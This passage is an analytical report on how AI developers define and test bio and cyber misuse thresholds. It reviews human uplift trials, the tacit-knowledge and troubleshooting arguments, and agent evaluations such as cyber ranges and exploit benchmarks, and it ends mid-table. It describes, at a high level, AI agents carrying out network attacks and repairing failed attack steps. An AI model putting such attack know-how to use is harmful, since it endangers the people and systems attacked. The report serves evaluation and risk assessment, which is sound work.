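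OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported the planned revision and new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for OpenAI's most capable training runs. When OpenAI designated Astra two weeks after the August publication, it still used the two Critical conditions from April 2025.

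### What each developer has to test

The most direct test for an information uplift threshold is a *human uplift trial*, which compares people who have AI help with people who have only the baseline. A *knowledge test*, which scores a model's answers to questions, is cheaper but can only provide evidence that a model falls short of the threshold. A model that can't answer a novice's questions is unlikely to get the novice through the work, but a model that answers them all may still fail to. OpenAI likewise says that some of its automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

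If a threshold concerns what a model can carry out itself, the developer can test the model without human participants. The developer gives an AI agent tools and checks whether it completes the task, often in a *cyber range*, a simulated network where attacks do no damage. A weakness of these tests is that the ranges may have no defenders, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. In biology, testing OpenAI's second Critical condition literally would mean letting a model make a dangerous biological agent, so an acceptable test would have to use a harmless substitute.

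The companies therefore need different evidence:

- **OpenAI** needs evidence about novices and experts for biology, but mostly agent tests for cyber.
- **Amazon** needs to test non-experts who can consult the model while they work, and to check that they succeed repeatedly.
- **Microsoft** needs participants at several skill levels, because its biology tiers distinguish experts with doctorates, people with some scientific education and low-skilled actors.
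- **Anthropic**, with a cyber threshold that covers enhancing or automating attacks, needs both human trials and agent tests to show that a model is below it. Either one could show that a model is above it.
- **Meta** needs to compare the cost and time of an attack with and without frontier AI, since most of its cyber scenarios depend on this.
- **Google** needs an estimate of expected harm, which no single test provides. It would have to feed test results into something like Murray and colleagues' model of yearly damage.

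In both of its briefs, the Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including *bottleneck assessments*, which check whether a model helps with the hardest steps. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### How much uplift is "significant"?

A common objection is that these thresholds depend on undefined words. The Frontier Model Forum found that every biology threshold on its list described the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and it acknowledged that developers must use their own judgement. If a trial found that 20% of novices completed a task with AI and 10% without it, one company could call the uplift significant and another could disagree without either breaking its own rules. In a footnote to version 1.1 of its framework, Meta admitted that the science was too weak for definitive numerical measures of uplift, and it left the final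 decision to senior staff.

The Forum mainly replies that crossing the consensus threshold should lead to further assessment or more safeguards, not to a final verdict on the model. A vague threshold does less damage if companies apply it cautiously. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. But a company under pressure to release a model can use the same vagueness to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

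Another option is to base thresholds on execution, because an evaluator can observe whether an agent completed an attack. This helps, but execution thresholds also contain undefined terms, such as "reasonably hardened" and "many", and the Forum found limited consensus on best practice in security. Google DeepMind used a number in version 2.0, the tenfold cut in cost, but Google dropped it seven months later. A number would make companies easier to compare, although a twofold cut in the cost of a catastrophic attack might matter more than a tenfold cut in the cost of a minor one.

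A different objection applies to Meta's version 1.1, where a model was High if it gave "significant uplift" towards an attack and Critical if it would "uniquely enable" one. Meta's label for High was "do not release" and its label for Critical was "stop development", but there may be no real line between the two levels. Meta counted an outcome as new if it was not already possible at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost. If an attack costs $1 million without AI and $500,000 with it, the model gives uplift to a group with $1 million but uniquely enables a group with $600,000. Any saving would put the attack within reach of some group that could not afford it before, so every High model would also be Critical.

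Meta could have answered this by fixing the attacker, the budget and the target in advance. If a model speeds up one task but the attacker still can't complete another, it provides uplift without enabling the attack. This distinction holds only for the chosen attacker, and the result might differ for one with slightly more money or skill. The choice of attacker matters especially for information uplift, because the person has to supply the remaining skill. An agent that completes the entire attack requires fewer assumptions about the person, but someone still has to show that the attack was impossible without it.

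In version 2, Meta relies much less on the distinction between enabling and uplift. A model is High if releasing it "could substantially contribute" to an attack scenario, and it can be Critical if continued development alone could do so. "Uniquely enable" remains only as another way for a model to be Critical, when Meta can't mitigate the risk of releasing it. Meta still has to decide how large a contribution is substantial.

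## How much does information alone help an attacker?

Most biology thresholds concern people who get advice from a model and do the work themselves. In experiments, AI advice helps novices a great deal with written biology problems. But in the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than novices without it, although those with AI tended to get further.

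### How a human uplift trial works

In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with the AI system or with only the baseline, usually the internet, so that differences in skill or motivation mostly even out. Everyone does the same task, and graders score the work, ideally without knowing which group produced it. The researchers then report the gap between the groups' scores as a difference or a ratio.

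Chance alone can produce a gap, especially in small groups. A *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. A *95% confidence interval* is a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

A small trial can easily miss a dangerous gain, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the AI is harmless. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a gain would be worrying, such as a fivefold one, and recruiting enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. Researchers who want to claim that a model is safe should use an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out a gain of that size.

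### What a knowledge test can add

Human trials can take months, and a developer may release several models in that time. Knowledge tests are quicker, especially when software grades them. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) automated the grading of laboratory instructions written by models, because expert graders are slow and expensive.

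Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using models' test scores to forecast uplift. Researchers would first use past trials to work out how scores relate to uplift. They could then estimate each new model's uplift from its scores, and run another human trial only as a spot check or when the estimate was worrying.

Using test scores to judge how much a model helps an attacker would work only if high scores mean that people can do more with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology. But experts wrote the questions in tests like this, in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

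### Early trials of attack planning

In the early trials, people planned an attack on paper. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) studied 15 teams, some with only the internet and some with a 2023 language model as well. Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The trade site AI CERTs reports that the teams with a model averaged 0.22 points lower (p = 0.64).

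RAND, which published the study, concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 15 teams. The trial is reasonable evidence against a large improvement in plans, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4 in 2024, with 50 experts and 50 students. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, summarise the result as mild uplift at most, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers make this correction because when they run many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can also hide real risks, and want researchers to publish results with and without correction.

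In 2025, Anthropic tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon with and without AI. According to the comparison table by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the group without AI, and the group using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 in a stricter safety category.

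Anthropic's trial had only eight to ten people in each group, so one or two unusually able participants could have changed the ratios considerably. The table lists no statistical test for these ratios. Better models could explain why the results are higher than those from 2024, but so could differences in the trials' tasks and scoring.

### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, which they solved on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology, answered written questions, alternating between AI access and the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to either AI access or the internet alone, usually for a single long task. People with AI access could use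 several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 5% accuracy means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which fits the study's adjusted estimates of about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of roughly 3.5, which is a large gain, though novices with AI still got more than four in five problems wrong.

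The gain varied between tests:

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Long-Form Virology was the only test without a gain. The researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper for the task, and they suspect this left the AI less to contribute. If so, some of the gain on other tests came from finding the right source.

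Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on these tests.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3% and the best model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. More than 80% of the participants with AI tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

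### The laboratory trial

Earlier studies of AI help in a real laboratory had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks between June and August 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that they didn't add up to a dangerous product.

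Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked their access to chatbots and AI search summaries. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI before the researchers assigned the groups.

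After that, the participants had to work without help from other people. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

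The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). This second result is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.025 would normally be, because the AI may have affected who kept attending and the researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

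Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the main measure's by coincidence.) The estimated probability of any improvement was 85.5%. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result is better treated as a rough estimate than a confirmed effect.

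They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA. People who get further might finish if given more than eight weeks, but the trial was too short to test this.

### Why gains on paper shrink at the bench

The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks from their headline figures. If novices without AI get 5% of written problems right, the odds ratio from Zhang and colleagues means that AI makes a correct answer about 3.6 times as likely, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The laboratory estimate of 1.42 has an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so the two intervals overlap slightly. A high baseline also limits the ratio for growing cells, because 55.3% of the internet group succeeded and even a perfect success rate with AI would have been only 1.8 times as high. A gap probably remains,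 and Hong and colleagues' data help to test several explanations for it.

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in models is unlikely to explain the gap. But these models had weaknesses that newer ones may not share. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group started requesting materials sooner than the internet group, but it requested the correct ones at about the same rate. The trial is therefore weak evidence about today's models, which are more than a year newer.

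Fewer participants completed the central tasks than expected. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. This is a good reason not to read much into the main result, but it's a weaker objection to the combined estimate, which used all five tasks and still makes a gain of more than 2.6 times unlikely.

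**Hands-on skill.** Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which suggests that some of what they needed was easier to learn by watching than by reading. But manual skill can't be the whole explanation, because AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which requires sterile technique and a trained eye, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Assembling DNA depended more on choosing the right components, and bad advice was part of the problem there.

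**How novices used the models.** The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap, though better use might have. In Zhang and colleagues' study, even novices with experience of testing or prompting language models often scored lower than the models alone. Over the eight weeks of the laboratory study, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

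A further explanation is that the two studies scored different things. In the computer study, participants mostly had to produce text or code, which a model can also produce. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the style of the answers that many contained text written by the models, so a participant could score well by passing on an answer they didn't understand. In the laboratory study, participants had to turn answers into living cells or a correct piece of DNA, and a model without automated equipment couldn't do that for them. Some of the gain in the computer study came from the model's own ability and didn't necessarily make participants more capable.

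The trial could understate or overstate what real attackers would gain from AI. It gave participants an equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so it didn't test whether AI helps people obtain materials or combine the tasks into a complete project. On the other hand, participants couldn't study between sessions, ask other people for help or continue after eight weeks.

### Writing a plan and improving one

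Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights distinguish *generative uplift*, in which an attacker gets a plan from AI, from *revisionist uplift*, in which an attacker uses AI to improve a plan they already have. They measured both in a study of 527 people with limited training, who planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials but did not carry out any part of their plans.

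The participants were in three groups. Group A planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. Group B planned without AI and then stopped, while group C planned with AI from the start. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved AI scored them for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The two measures are:

generative uplift = average score of group C − average first-day score of groups A and B

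revisionist uplift = average second-day score of group A − average first-day score of group A

If the first-day plans written without AI average 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, group C's plans average 6, and group A's revised plans average 5, then generative uplift is 2 points and revisionist uplift is 1 point.

The researchers called uplift "material" only if both measures were statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scale. The unnamed model, which Amazon had not yet released, met this standard only for radiological attacks. Amazon then added safeguards, and Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again. In chemistry, the model helped people improve the practical side of their plans but not the science. The team found the least cause for concern in biology.

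In at least one field, generative and revisionist uplift were both significant but in opposite directions, so testing only one could have been misleading. Requiring both kinds of uplift before judging a model unsafe is also risky, because a model that greatly helped people write new plans could pass as safe if it didn't help them revise old ones.

The revisionist measure may also overstate uplift. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of four extra hours and a second look. The researchers could have fixed this by asking some of group B to return for the second day with only the internet.

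The study also shows why good instructions are not enough to establish uplift. Experts rated the model's instructions as at least as good as an expert's in 69% of the chemical plans made with AI, but the chemical plans didn't meet the standard for material uplift. A test of the model's answers alone might have raised more alarm than the comparison with people who had the internet.

### Novices learning to hack

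Human trials of AI advice in cyber have been less informative. *Hacking with AI*, from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes an experiment from June 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. Four people played online games that teach basic hacking, using ChatGPT for some levels and Google Search for others. Three had never written code, and one had three years of experience.

ChatGPT helped participants produce working code and commands faster. It was most useful when they knew what they wanted, such as a command to find a particular file, and less useful on open-ended problems. One participant found ChatGPT easier but felt that searching Google gave them a better understanding of what they were doing.

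The novices also struggled to recognise mistakes. In one puzzle, ChatGPT had to reverse a 30-character string and got 25 characters in the right place. The beginning and end were correct, so the answer looked right at a glance. One participant spent more than an hour on the wrong path because ChatGPT gave them an incorrect value.

Results from four people using a 2023 model can't provide a useful estimate of uplift today. RAND's later cyber experiment was also largely inconclusive. But DFRLab's observations match one of Hong and colleagues' explanations for their laboratory results, that novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. More accurate models would reduce this problem even if their users learned nothing about hacking or biology.

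## Is troubleshooting telling or doing?

Troubleshooting in a chat is information uplift, because the person still performs every step of the attack. But it is closer to execution than an ordinary explanation is, because the AI, rather than the person, works out why a step failed. Experts usually learn to do this through long practice, so a novice who can leave it to the AI needs less skill.

Troubleshooting can begin only after something has gone wrong, whereas instructions can be written before anyone starts work. A bread recipe may list causes of flat dough, such as dead yeast, water that was too hot or a cold room, but a baker whose dough is flat still has to work out which one applies. If the baker tells a chatbot what the dough looks like and what they did, they can get an answer about that particular loaf.

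| Part of a retry | Instructions only | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | Person | Person | AI |
| Describing it to someone else | Not needed | Person | Not needed |
| Finding the cause | Person | AI | AI |
| Making the change and trying again | Person | Person | AI |

A colleague or an online forum can give the same kind of help as a chatbot, so interactive advice is not new. But an attacker who asks an expert why an experiment keeps failing may have to explain what the experiment is for.

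### Skill that is hard to write down

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that is hard to write down, such as a baker's sense of when dough is ready. People gain it through practice and often can't explain it fully. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) says it is hard to record because it is personal and tied to a particular context.

Many biosecurity researchers have argued that the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. A published procedure leaves out many small judgements, which scientists learn by working beside someone experienced. An attacker usually has no such teacher, so far fewer people can carry out a published procedure than can read it. Zhang and colleagues, citing work from 2014 and 2018, call specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons.

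How much AI weakens this barrier depends on why the knowledge is unwritten. Sometimes only a few people know a fact and none of them has published it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes test questions that a person could answer only by knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors. Other questions in the set concern failures that only someone who had tried the procedure would understand. Once somebody puts such knowledge into words, a model can pass it on. Manual skill, such as a steady hand, is different because reading a description of it doesn't train the muscles.

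The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, and gives a model's score on a written test as its example. A written test can cover only the tacit knowledge that someone has put into words, so the score is good evidence that AI can spread little-known facts but weak evidence that it can replace practice.

The barrier may also have been lower than people assumed. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle to grow cells because the task relies on tacit knowledge, but more than half of their internet-only group managed it.

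### Three tries at one step

A simple calculation shows why diagnosis could matter more than better instructions. Suppose that an attacker gets three tries at a step, with chances of success p₁, p₂ and p₃. The chance of succeeding at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

With a 10% chance of success on each of three tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 27.1%. Better instructions might raise the chance to 20% on every try. Diagnosis leaves the first try at 10%, but it might raise the chance to 30% on the second and 50% on the third.

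| Help | After one try | After two tries | After three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 19% | 27.1% |
| Better instructions | 20% | 36% | 48.8% |
| Diagnosis after each failure | 10% | 37% | 68.5% |

These figures are invented, and the ranking of the rows depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Diagnosis is worthless with one attempt, about as useful as better instructions with two, and clearly more useful with three. A trial that gave participants only one attempt would therefore show no benefit from diagnosis.

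The example also assumes that the attacker can make three attempts, recognises each failure and, without AI, learns nothing from it. If experience alone raised the chance of success from 10% on the first attempt to 15% on the second and 20% on the third, the overall chance of success without AI would be 38.8%, and the gain from diagnosis would shrink from 41.4 percentage points to 29.7.

The assumption that every diagnosis is right is more doubtful. If only half are right, and a wrong one doesn't change the chance that the next try succeeds, the chance of success after three tries falls to 48.7%, almost the same as with better instructions. The case for worrying about troubleshooting therefore depends heavily on how accurate the models' diagnoses are.

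### How well models diagnose on paper

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, says the 322 questions in its Virology Capabilities Test (2025) focus on troubleshooting experiments and draw on tacit and visual knowledge. They cover methods that someone could misuse but leave out overtly hazardous material.

Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick all the correct ones. Someone who marked each statement true or false at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, which may therefore be little better than guessing.

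Models have improved quickly on this test. According to Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025), GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched the median virologist. A year later, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. It scored 52.0%, more than double the experts' average in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had beaten them all.

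SecureBio often gave experts only some of the questions, so beating every expert is less conclusive than it sounds. GPT-5.5 also failed to pick all the right statements and no wrong ones on nearly half the questions, although some of those answers were probably mostly right.

The choice of human comparison matters too. OpenAI's set of questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covers all five stages that OpenAI distinguishes in making a biological threat. Every model OpenAI tested in August 2025 beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. A lone novice has no experts to ask, but for an attacker with a team of specialists, the consensus is the more relevant comparison, and by that standard these models added less.

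Choosing from a list is also easier than working out a cause unprompted. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids this problem by asking open-ended questions about common failures in experiments. Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best systems scored almost 90% higher than the 44% baseline in relative terms, which is a score of a little over 80%. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every leading model AISI was testing did so. However, language models graded the answers, and AISI acknowledges that it is still working out how to validate such graders.

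AISI also found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Like the better instructions in the example, this help comes before the first try, so the result doesn't show what happens after an experiment fails.

### Ten novices at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its premise is that, for people untrained in biology, lack of skill is often a bigger barrier than lack of knowledge. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT (running the o1 model) and the internet, and five to use only the internet.

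Over about three days, each person had to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and produce a protein. The researchers supplied all the materials and allowed two attempts. They then tested the samples for the protein.

| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Protein confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

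The results are consistent with AI helping, as the researchers say, but also with it having no effect. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would put the group using it ahead by at least two first-attempt successes about a quarter of the time.

Any benefit from AI diagnosis should have been clearest on the second attempt, but the success rate was the same with and without ChatGPT. Of the people who had failed once, one of two with ChatGPT finished, as did two of four without it. But when participants in either group got stuck, an expert gave them brief guidance before they tried again. Because the internet-only group therefore had some human troubleshooting, the comparison doesn't isolate what AI diagnosis adds.

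The researchers suggest improving future studies by introducing a problem that is hard to diagnose without AI, such as a mislabelled sample or a missing ingredient. Everyone would then face the same hidden fault, so the difference between the groups would depend more on diagnosis and less on who happened to make a mistake.

AISI mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. AISI published no figures for these studies. Determination could also explain the link, since determined people both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues found no significant link of this kind in their larger trial.

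### What novices leave out

A test question about a failed experiment usually contains the facts needed to solve it, but a novice's description of their own failure may not. The baker with flat dough might report the flour, the oven and the rising time but leave out the boiling water, because they don't know that it kills yeast. A model could answer every test question about yeast correctly and still give this baker the wrong advice.

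Some novices won't report a problem at all, because they are sure the step worked. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study were overconfident with or without AI. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

The usual reply is that a chatbot can ask questions, such as how hot the baker's water was, and look at photographs, which may show something the baker didn't think to mention. AISI tested part of this with questions that pair an image with the kind of wording a novice would use, on problems such as contamination, identifying colonies in a dish and reading an instrument. Until recently, models gave much worse advice on these questions than a doctoral student in the right laboratory would have. In mid-2025, models beat the experts for the first time, on tasks where the experts had scored between 42% and 64%.

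This only partly answers the objection, because AISI's researchers prepared the images and questions. In a real laboratory, the novice has to notice that something looks wrong and photograph the right thing. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

While designing their study, the Los Alamos researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with live video and voice. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly used text instead. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Newer models may well handle video better, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

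Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that dialogue helps people correct mistakes. On most of their tests, novices with AI improved their scores as they kept working, while the scores of those without it barely changed. The researchers also used language models to analyse what participants wrote, and found that having AI led to a 37-percentage-point increase in the share of responses that involved correcting a major error, but no significant change in the rate of independent explanation. They suggest that error correction may account for more of the gain than explanation. Only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help, so people may not notice where most of the benefit comes from.

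The estimate for error correction is imprecise, with an interval from about 6 to 67 percentage points. The participants were also working at a computer, where they could paste a problem into the chat exactly as it appeared. A novice whose experiment fails first has to observe what happened and describe it in words.

### When the agent reads the error

An agent working on a computer reads the error message and applies the fix itself. No person has to notice or describe the failure, so troubleshooting becomes execution. In at least one recorded attack, an agent dealt with a failed login this way.

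Commercial agents already do this in ordinary work. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, OpenAI says Astra can install and test software autonomously and troubleshoot problems that appear on the screen. OpenAI also says that during long debugging sessions, earlier models repeatedly condensed their work into a summary, which could leave out why a fix had failed. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier messages and results. In the retry example, forgetting why the second try failed could push the chance of success on the third back down from 50%. The claims about these models are OpenAI's own, and they concern legitimate software work.

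An agent can also make up for poor diagnosis by trying more often. With a 10% chance on each try and no learning, eleven tries give a 68.6% chance of success, about the same as three tries with good diagnosis. Eleven tries might take a person weeks in a laboratory, while an agent on a computer might need a few minutes. This works only if the tries are independent and failures have minor consequences. An agent that sends the same wrong password eleven times has no better chance than it had on the first try, and it may lock the account.

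A person sometimes stays involved. If an agent finds the cause of a failure and then waits for someone to approve the fix, that person can still stop the attack but no longer needs to understand it. In a laboratory without automated equipment, the AI can only advise, because someone has to notice that the cells have died, show the AI what they look like and repeat the work by hand.

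## How is an agent's ability to carry out an attack measured?

Agent tests measure *end-to-end task completion*, which is whether an agent finishes a whole task rather than describing it or doing parts of it. In April 2026, Britain's AISI reported the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. By December, two newer models had broken into a better-protected network in every run that wasn't cut short.

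These tests measure what an agent can do by itself. They don't measure how much a particular attacker gains from the agent, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Why a knowledge test isn't enough

In a knowledge test, a wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next. In an attack, one failed step can end the whole attempt. If a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any failure is final, its chance of finishing is:

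P = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that would score 95% on a test of the separate steps therefore fails the whole task nearly two times in three.

An agent that can recover from failures is much more likely to finish. If it notices and repairs half of its failures, each step effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the chance of finishing rises to about 60%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is about 90%. A knowledge test can't measure this ability because nothing goes wrong during the test. On a real computer, a connection drops, a program is the wrong version, or a command returns nothing, and the agent has to work out whether the step failed or there was nothing to report.

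The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and fail independently, which is rarely true. An agent that always succeeds at 19 steps and always fails at the twentieth also has an average success rate of 95%, but never completes the attack.

### Four kinds of test

Evaluators use four main kinds of test, and each is closer to a real attack than the one above it in this table.

| Test | What the agent gets | How evaluators check success | What the test leaves out |
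|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A question, often without tools | They compare the answer with a key or an expert's marking guide | Acting, dealing with broken tools, recovering from mistakes |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | Hacking tools and one target with a weakness | The agent submits a hidden piece of text | Linking many steps across several machines |
| Cyber ranges | Tools, a starting position in a simulated network and a final goal | They count the stages reached and check the final goal | Usually defenders, real users and the first break-in |
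| Tests on real software | A real program, such as a browser, on an isolated machine | They check whether the agent's attack works on the program | Finding a victim, avoiding detection, making use of the access |

Knowledge questions were the first tests to become uninformative about the best models. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. Models have since far surpassed the experts in biology, but AISI calls knowledge alone "far from sufficient" for matching the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate can give. A low score isn't fully reassuring either, because an agent with a search tool can look up what the model doesn't know.

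*Capture-the-flag* puzzles come from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, where a player can reach it only by exploiting a weakness. Scoring is easy because the agent either gets the flag or doesn't. AISI sorts its puzzles into four difficulty levels. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. However, each puzzle tests a narrow skill, and the player already knows there is a weakness to find.

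Strong models now solve nearly all of some sets of short challenges, so these sets no longer show which model is more capable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model that OpenAI designated as Critical, reports that Astra averaged 100% success on single network attack challenges, compared with 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In finding and exploiting software flaws, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 85%. Astra was barely better at evasion (avoiding detection), with 52% to Sol's 51%.

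Tests on real software avoid the suspicion that the evaluators built an easy target. ExploitBench, for example, uses serious flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity*, by the security vendor MindFort, explains that the agent succeeds only if it can run code of its choice on real versions of Chrome. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on OpenAI's newer test, which uses more recent flaws. Familiarity with the older flaws could explain the drop, but the recent ones may also have been harder. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark than ExploitBench.

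### "The Last Ones"

The best-known cyber range is AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover the initial break-in. The agent can use up to 100 million *tokens*, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

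AISI published the first two results below in April 2026. The other two come from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May after receiving a newer *checkpoint*, or saved version, of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Runs finished | Average steps completed |
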